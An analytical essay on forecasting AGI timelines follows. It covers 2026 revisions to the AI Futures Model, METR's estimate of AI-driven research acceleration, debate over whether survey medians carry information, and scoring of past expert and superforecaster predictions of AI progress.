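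It is hard to decide how closely these models should have to match past data. Kwa would like to test the simpler model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably impossible, because the model mainly describes AI automating AI research, and very little of that happened before 2025. A good fit to earlier data would show that the model had the ordinary growth of computing power and algorithms right. It would be little evidence that the model had the feedback from automation right, and that feedback produces the early dates.

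The AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 model six months after the critique. With median parameters and shrinking doublings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
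| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as a limit on research | About 1 year |

Modeling changes account for more of the delay than new evidence about AI does. The two-year item came partly from a bug and partly from an unnoticed assumption that software improvements don't get harder to find. Critics could find such errors only because the code was public, but the errors show that a detailed model can be off by years for reasons unrelated to AI.

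### What moved the dates in 2026

The forecasters revised their dates three times during 2026, each time to earlier ones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April revision to progress in coding. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the set of test tasks from 170 to 228, and the horizon grew faster on the new set. Results for new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

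| Update | Forecaster | Median for an Automated Coder | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Horizon doubling time cut from 5.5 to 4 months; required horizon cut from 3 years to 1 |
| April | Lifland | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Horizon doubling time cut from 5.5 to 4.5 months |
| August | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Uplift and revenue methods added; one month for the pace of progress relative to AI 2027 |
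| August | Lifland | Mid-2030 to January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods added |

Brendan Halstead first used the model to forecast in August and gave January 2029. Kokotajlo based the one-month adjustment to his date on a comparison of events with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated that real progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

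The August dates also have a new condition, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had not been clear about this before, though some had already assumed it. The condition can only make the date earlier for forecasters who had allowed for government intervention, so part of the August change may not reflect any news about AI.

The most important reason for the forecasters' November revision was a report by METR. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's figures. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.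 Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

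Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up research labor to double overall progress by improving software alone. Effective compute grows partly because companies use more computing power, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Assuming labor and experiments matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

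Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. To get new dates, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because it implied that the speedup was growing more slowly. Simpler calculations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

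The surprise concerns the speedup from AI before full automation. The authors had reduced this speedup in the model in December 2025, which moved the date two years later. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. February 2027 is therefore hard to rely on. It comes from a small set of unusual runs of a model that had just failed, and those runs may match METR's estimate for the wrong reasons.

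The date is also sensitive to the measurement. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were as low as 1.3. If AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.2, no more than the forecasters had assumed for May.

Researchers can test one consequence of the selected runs before 2027. In the median selected run, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher at an AI company by September 2026. In August, Halstead had mentioned preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Those results fit the selected runs, but much of a researcher's judgement concerns questions that nobody can check so quickly.

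## The argument that a median without a causal model tells us nothing

People can inspect the parts of a causal model and find errors in them, as titotal did with the AI 2027 model, but they can't do this with a survey's median. Some critics conclude that the median is worthless, however many people answered and however carefully analysts combined the answers, because hardly any respondent knows how AGI would come about.

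### What it means for a forecast to carry information

A panel's median carries information about when AGI will arrive if the panel would probably have given a different median had the true date been different. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near and a 70% chance that it is far off. She also believes that a certain panel would give a median before 2050 with probability 0.7 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is far off. The panel's median turns out to be before 2050. By Bayes' rule, her probability that AGI is near should now be

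(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 37.5%

If the median had been later than 2050, her probability would have fallen to about 20%. Learning this panel's median reduces her uncertainty, measured as entropy, by a small amount, about 3% on average.

How far she moves depends on the ratio between her two probabilities for the panel. If they were 0.9 and 0.3, she would go from 30% to 56%. If they were 0.55 and 0.5, she would reach only 32%. If they were equal, she would stay at 30% however large the panel was. In effect, the critics claim that the two probabilities are equal or nearly so.

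Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, came close to making this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that people say a technology is fifty years away whenever they can't see how to build it, and that it feels the same to them whether it is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

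Such cases show that experts sometimes say "fifty years" when a technology is near. To establish that the words carry no information, Yudkowsky would also need to show that experts say them no more often when the technology is far off, but he does not count how often they say them in either case.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay points out that a forecast can stay the same until the last moment and still be correct. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. This forecast gives no warning that the 1 is about to come, but it is still useful to someone who hasn't seen the die and thought it might have a thousand sides. A panel might likewise know roughly how likely AGI is to arrive in a typical year, with no idea which year it will be.

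### The argument in four premises

The full argument combines claims from several writers:

1. There is no record of comparable cases from which to calculate when AGI will arrive.
2. Without such a record, or feedback on similar forecasts, a person's judgement is reliable only if it rests on a model of how the event comes about.
3. Most people who answer questions about AGI have no such model.
4. Averaging can't supply knowledge that no member of the group has.

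If all four are true, the median carries no information.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking people to trust her judgement. Scientists can use both cases and theory to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither basis for estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction, and call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also doubt that averaging helps, because forecasters may share biases and none has a reliable basis for an estimate.

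Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about extinction and government policy, though, and would accept only part of the argument as applied to dates. They think forecasters can usefully predict AI milestones, and that past success in doing so is evidence of future success. Their objection to AGI forecasts is mainly about definitions. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate. But the question defined parity by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they considered too weak a test to matter for policy.

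The claim that respondents have no model comes mostly from Yudkowsky, who wrote of the debate about AGI dates, "I think we're looking at no models." He cited the gap between the HLMI and full-automation dates in AI Impacts' 2016 survey as an example of what happens when people have to estimate something they can't.

Writers on the forum LessWrong make a similar complaint when they ask for "gears-level" models. LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page defines these as models whose parts constrain each other so tightly that it is hard to imagine one part being different while the rest stay the same. Some LessWrong writers would rather have one prediction from an expert with a gears-level model of AGI than the predictions of every skilled forecaster without such a model.

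Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite preference. If they had to rely on anyone's estimates of AI risk, they would choose forecasting specialists over AI experts, because past research found that experts in a subject forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. Yudkowsky trusts neither group, because he thinks only people who know what the leading project knows can see a breakthrough coming, and even they can rarely time it more than a year or two ahead.

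The critics also draw different practical lessons. Yudkowsky wants people to work on AI safety now because he thinks no clear warning will come. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development that rest on such numbers.

### Whether there are comparable cases

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how much we can learn from cases that only loosely resemble AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

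Laplace's rule, with its unrealistic even odds of success in the first year, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. In the simplest version of Davidson's repair, the forecaster sets the first-year chance at 1/X instead. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is then

m / (X − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. With 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, it gives 16/81, or 20%. If X is 300, the chance is 16/379, or about 4%.

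Davidson chose X by looking at broad classes of technology, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and technologies that transformed work and society. He concluded that X should probably be between 100 and 1,000. Counting attempts by growth in research effort or computing power raises the chance of AGI, because both were rising fast, so many attempts fit into a few years. The table shows the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, for research starting in 1956.

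| What counts as an attempt | Low starting chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A set percentage rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A set percentage rise in computing power used | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson weighted these versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

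So loosely comparable cases do exist, and they rule out some conclusions. For example, sixty-four years of failure isn't strong evidence that AGI is far away. In Davidson's framework, putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% mainly reflects a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that choosing a reference class comes down to intuition, and an eighteen-fold range supports this. Davidson himself calls the choices "highly subjective". A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of his method, objects that AI research had no clear first trial and calls the prior "useless". Davidson answers that the method is a way of spreading probability over the total effort that AGI might take, which doesn't require believing in literal trials. Other ways of spreading it give similar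 results if the inputs are similar.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation would have given the same result in 2021 whether AGI was due in 2030 or 2090, because it uses only the effort so far, the expected growth in effort and the fact that AGI has not arrived. Davidson intended it as a starting point that people would adjust using evidence about how close AGI is. Surveyed researchers presumably try to consider that evidence, so their answers could contain information that the reference class lacks.

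### Judgement, feedback and track records

People can forecast well without being able to write down a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records have been invaluable in geopolitics, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasters for twenty years. Even unusual geopolitical events resemble earlier ones. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

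This success is consistent with the premise about judgement, because geopolitical forecasters get feedback. The argument depends on whether their skill carries over to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because the two subjects are too different.

AGI dates are a less extreme case, because many AI questions resolve within a year or two and forecasters can build a track record on AI itself. That record is still only indirect evidence of how well they can predict AGI, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn, there is a huge gap between benchmark scores and real-world effects. A forecaster who accurately predicts how AI will score on exams may still be unable to predict when it will replace accountants.

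Their most technical objection to track records applies much more to extinction than to dates. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second overestimates the probability of rare disasters, perhaps ten-thousandfold, but her score barely changes. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or a hundred million under a logarithmic score, to have a 95% chance of telling the two apart.

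Forecasts of AGI dates mostly involve middling probabilities, where errors show up much sooner. Suppose one forecaster says 20% on questions where the true chance is 40%, and another correctly says 40%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be 0.04 worse on average. If both answer the same set of about 65 independent questions, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

### What respondents know without having a model

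Yudkowsky's best evidence that experts have no models comes from a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not reach within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%.

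The silence suggests that the panel's confidence about AGI didn't come from a worked-out view of progress. Anyone who knows what AI will be unable to do in ten years should find a two-year question easier. But in Yudkowsky's own account, the researchers fell silent because they began consulting "their rough, scarce-formed intuitive models" and realized how uncertain they were. So they did have models, though rough ones. People who have trained AI systems for years may have a sense of which problems can be solved with more data and computing power, even if they can't put it into equations.

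Yudkowsky doubts that this sense is much use for predicting dates. Researchers feel how hard things are with current tools, which improve quickly. He estimates that one computer-science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks about five years earlier. A researcher who judges how far away AGI is by present difficulty will therefore tend to give dates that are too late. Biased forecasts can still be informative, though. If everyone's dates are twenty years too late but move earlier as AGI gets closer, a reader can learn from the change. The AI Impacts answers did move earlier after ChatGPT came out, under different wordings.

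In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters explained their reasoning at length. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations and found hardly any quantitative models, mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run better. These explanations concern what a powerful AI would do, and nobody has data on that. We can learn less from them about how the same people estimate when it will arrive, because for that question forecasters can consult trends in computing power and test scores.

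Some forecasters do use models to estimate dates. Epoch AI notes that the forecasting team Samotsvety moved its AGI dates earlier largely because its members had shifted from reference classes to models of how AI progresses. Epoch also compared five models with five sets of judgements, mostly from 2022. When weighted by how much Epoch's staff trusted each one, the models gave a 27% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050, and the judgements gave 57%. Epoch used a different rule to combine each group, but a weighted mean of the judgements also gives 57%, so the choice of rule doesn't explain the gap.

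Epoch takes the gap as a sign that people's judgements draw on a lot of information or reasoning that the models leave out. People may also have used the same models with different inputs, or ignored the models that gave late dates. Expectations have since moved toward the judgements. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's model, says the current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This shift is encouraging for judgement, although a change in opinion doesn't show that the judgements were right.

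### When averaging adds knowledge

If nobody in a group knows anything about when AGI will arrive, averaging their answers produces a stable number that carries no information about the date. But a group can collectively know things that no single member knows.

Suppose the date of AGI is 2045, shifted six years earlier or later by each of three factors: chip progress, algorithms and investment. Each of three experts knows about a different factor and nothing about the other two. If all three factors turn out favorably, AGI arrives in 2027, but each expert forecasts 2039, so the average is 2039. If all three turn out badly, AGI arrives in 2063 and the average is 2051. The average is too close to 2045 in both cases, but it shifts in the right direction, even though no expert has a model of the whole. A reader who knew how the experts' knowledge was divided could triple the average's distance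 from 2045 and get the exact date.

This works because the three effects add up. Suppose instead that AGI needs three separate breakthroughs and arrives with the last of them. Three experts each correctly predict a different breakthrough, in 2030, 2035 and 2060, and each gives that year as the date of AGI. Their average is about 2042, eighteen years too early. The correct answer is the latest date, but only someone who knows that AGI needs all three breakthroughs would choose it over the average. One of the models that Epoch AI reviewed, on copying a human brain into a computer, has this structure: it estimates when hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will each be ready, and takes the latest date.

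So the premise that averaging can't supply missing knowledge is only partly right, because averaging can pool separate facts but can't show how they combine. In AI progress, some factors can probably make up for others and some can't. Extra investment can partly make up for slow algorithms, but it won't help if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had. Shared error also limits averaging, since experts who all know the same fragment have nothing to pool.

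### The same objection to models

Anyone who rejects medians for lacking a causal model needs a reason to think causal models do better. Yudkowsky doesn't think they do. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary dialogue with people who calculated AGI dates from the brain or from evolution. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that around 2010 supercomputers would match the brain's computing power and strong AI would arrive. He estimated that power at about 10 trillion operations a second. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but strong AI had not arrived by 2010.

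Yudkowsky says that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing the minimum IQ today. Using several estimates of that IQ, each with wide error bars, wouldn't help.

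The dialogue mainly criticizes Cotra's biological anchors model. Yudkowsky objects most to its estimate of how much computing power AGI requires, because he expects the first AGI to use computing power quite differently from a brain. He also mocks the model's rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved far too low, as one of the "tunable underdetermined parameters" that let the model produce a date thirty years away. He cites a saying, which he attributes to Charles Platt, that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years away.

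The error in that rate also shows why models are useful, because Alexander could find it by checking the inputs one by one. If a survey respondent had given 2052 for the same bad reason, nobody would have found the error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also credits the report with getting the scaling hypothesis right and anticipating the AI boom.

Newer models don't need an estimate of the brain's computing power, but their developers still have to guess how capable an AI must be to replace programmers. These models are barely gears-level by LessWrong's standard, because Daniel Kokotajlo could raise the coding uplift required for an Automated Coder from 20 to 32 without contradicting anything else in the calculation. A model with tightly connected parts can still be wrong. *Gears in understanding*, the post that introduced the idea, compares these tight connections to sharp lines on a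 roadmap, which make the map clearer whether or not it matches the roads.

Combining models also takes judgement. When Epoch AI asked its staff how much weight each model deserved, one person gave the biological anchors model 42% and another gave it 83%. A model cannot calculate the probability that it is wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor use this point to argue that any forecast which allows for such errors must be a guess. If judgement without a model were worthless, the final probabilities of people who build models would be worthless too.

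### Popper and Deutsch on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt long-range forecasts in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific methods, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Therefore nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper thought this was a matter of logic and applied equally to a scientist, a calculating machine or a whole society trying to predict its own future results.

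In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch uses the argument to distinguish between prediction, which follows from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Someone playing Russian roulette doesn't know what will happen, but she knows the possible outcomes and their odds. When the outcome depends on knowledge nobody has created yet, Deutsch says, even the possible outcomes are unknown, so a probability has no basis. He also believes that AGI depends on this kind of knowledge, because nobody can yet explain how minds create new explanations.

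Popper's argument, taken strictly, concerns the content of discoveries, and a forecaster can sometimes predict their rate without knowing their content. Moravec couldn't have designed the supercomputers of 2002, but he correctly expected computing power to keep growing fast, and may even have underestimated the pace. Yudkowsky similarly thinks forecasters can predict that AGI will arrive eventually, even though nobody knows its design. But he thinks they can almost never time a new technology until it is about two years away.

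Popper would reply that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and that a forecaster who doesn't know those conditions can't tell when the trend will end. This objection applies more strongly to medians than to causal models. Popper accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. A model's date is a prediction of this kind, for example "2032 if computing power keeps growing at this rate and present methods are enough". A survey median combines estimates from hundreds of people whose conditions are unstated, so nobody can check whether those conditions still hold. A model's date loses this advantage when someone quotes it without its conditions.

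The model's advantage over the survey also disappears if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, because the model applies only if present methods are enough. The strength of Popper's argument against a model therefore depends on how much unforeseen knowledge AGI still requires. The AI Futures forecasters expect faster computers and a steady supply of ordinary improvements to be enough, so they need to estimate only the rate of improvement. Someone who shares Deutsch's view can't give a date, and for the same reason can't say that AGI is a long way off.

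### A weaker conclusion

A median can carry some information even without a causal model. Loosely comparable cases, feedback on questions that resolve sooner, and knowledge scattered among the respondents can each make the median depend a little on the truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds "genuine predictive signal" in trends in computing power, in investment, and in AI's regular improvement with scale. Panelists who follow these trends can pick up some of that signal without building a causal model.

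The argument does support a weaker claim, that nobody can tell from a median alone how much information it carries. The reader at the start of this section could update only because she had probabilities for what the panel would say if AGI were near (0.7) or far (0.5). No survey publishes such figures, and neither a large sample nor a narrow error band can replace them. She has to estimate them from other evidence, such as the panel's record on earlier questions, its reactions to news and the reasons its members gave. Without such evidence, she should let the median change her mind only slightly.

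Ignoring the median doesn't justify expecting AGI later, because no date is a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character insists that anyone unsure of an early date should move toward a later one, because a wider distribution is more humble. Yudkowsky answers with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. It is extremely wide, but it isn't humble, because it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

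The argument is strongest as a case for publishing reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with a clear account of the evidence and process behind it. They praise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for providing one, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only aggregate numbers. If a panel's members explain that they expect AGI around 2050 because AI still fails at projects lasting several weeks, readers will know to discount that date once AI succeeds at them. Readers given only "2050" have to wait for the next survey to find out whether the panel's estimate has changed.

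## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI's arrival yet, but the panels that make them have also predicted test scores, mathematical results and company revenue. Many of those predictions can now be checked, and in most of them the panels expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Scoring forecasts and counting surprises

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. The Brier score has this property. Someone who believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p* expects a score of

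q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If she believes 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for rounding down to zero.

A score on one question is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is, because an event with a 20% chance should still happen one time in five. Over many questions, about half the outcomes should land above a calibrated forecaster's median.

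Benchmark scores rise together when models improve, so one mistake about the pace of AI can make a panel's forecasts too low on ten benchmarks at once. If the ten questions were independent, all ten scores would come in above a calibrated panel's medians only once in 1,024 tries. The formula for correlated forecasters also works for correlated questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten questions carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

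Many recent forecasts seem to have been wrong for the same reason. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend held, so forecasts that assumed the slower one were too low on test after test.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The 2016 respondents did well. They were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They correctly dated the history essay to 2023.

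The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI had reached nine of the milestones by the time Alexander graded them. All nine came before the respondents' median dates, and eight came before their 90% intervals began. AI had already reached three of them before the survey went out. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five more, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

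The count of nine milestones early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it appears. No milestone in the 2022 survey had a median date before 2024, so none could have been late by 2023, and five of the nine came from a single product. Still, eight of the 32 milestones had already arrived before respondents' forecast intervals began. Even if respondents gave each milestone a 10% chance of arriving that early, only about three should ever have done so.

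Alexander suspects that researchers tend to say a hard-sounding task is the same number of years away whenever someone asks. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had given the same number of years both times. This habit didn't make forecasts inaccurate in 2016, when tasks of medium difficulty were five to ten years away, but by 2022 some were only months away. Researchers were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would manage the tasks. The correlation between the dates they predicted and the actual dates was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds before it managed any other task, but it still couldn't do so in 2023.

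The 2016 survey's record was good at first, but its dates for mathematics were far too late. The median respondent expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066, and the median date in the 2022 survey was 2037. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

The largest error came from the survey of December 2024. Its median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054, 29 years away, but AI solved one 21 months later. LEAP's panel did less badly in 2025 on an easier question, which required only that AI give substantial help. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040 for a Millennium Prize problem. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the same panel gave it a 20% chance by 2030. At those odds, a solution by 2030 would be surprising but would not show that the forecast was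 wrong.

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because coming up with new ideas seemed likely to be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities, so their results are easier to score. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI's performance on tests. Three of these were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right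 and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four questions, by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 65 to 1 that the experts had the better view of AI, but only if the questions were independent. If they all measured the same unexpected improvement in language models, they count as roughly one observation, and the odds are nearer 3 to 1. The experts still expected progress to be much slower than it was. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that they had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030.

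Forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. These overestimates are why superforecasters and experts could both miss badly on AI and still tie across all 38 questions.

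The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it beat a rule that predicts no change, but it did not beat a rule that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters were less accurate than both rules. These comparisons cover all the tournament's subjects, not just AI, and both rules benefited from questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen, so the results don't show that extending the trend would have beaten the median forecast on AI.

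Metaculus users seem to have had a similar problem with AI. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, in which Metaculus beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, found that users also underestimated progress on benchmarks in a Metaculus tournament with prize money, which should have encouraged careful answers.

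### LEAP's first results

LEAP's early results come mainly from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with what happened in an October 2026 review. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The original forecasts mostly support this.

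The clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Either score meets or exceeds the forecast for the end of 2030, about five years early.

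However, the test has only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. A score of 33% therefore means five problems solved, and the 2026 forecast means about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems AI systems had already solved.

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes part of the error to thinking in percentage points. On the steady logarithmic trend AI had been following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

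The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast of AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The model that METR added on 8 May had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded only the public's median. Todd's account, in which most people expected three hours and AI got there in April, therefore needs correcting. The question doesn't resolve until the end of December, but most of the growth that panelists expected by then came within three weeks of the survey opening on 20 April, when the best known horizon was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters also predicted a slightly longer horizon than experts did, so the ranking in which superforecasters do worst fits the 2022 tournament better than LEAP's 2026 survey.

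Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by December may turn out to be too high.

Use of AI at work also beat the near-term forecast, but this may not matter much for the 2030 forecast. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. For 2030, the median expert forecast 18% of US work hours, about four times the level of late 2024. Steady growth to that level would be about 26% a year, putting the figure between 5% and 6% at the end of 2025. Use of AI at work was therefore roughly on track for the panel's 2030 forecast, while programming scores were five years ahead of the panel's expectations.

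### A crowd that was about right

In the 2025 AI forecasting survey, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of that year, and they forecast benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The survey's entrants also gave a median year of 2030 for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
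|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
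| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast makes the group look somewhat more accurate than it was, because OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on that benchmark while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before it came out.

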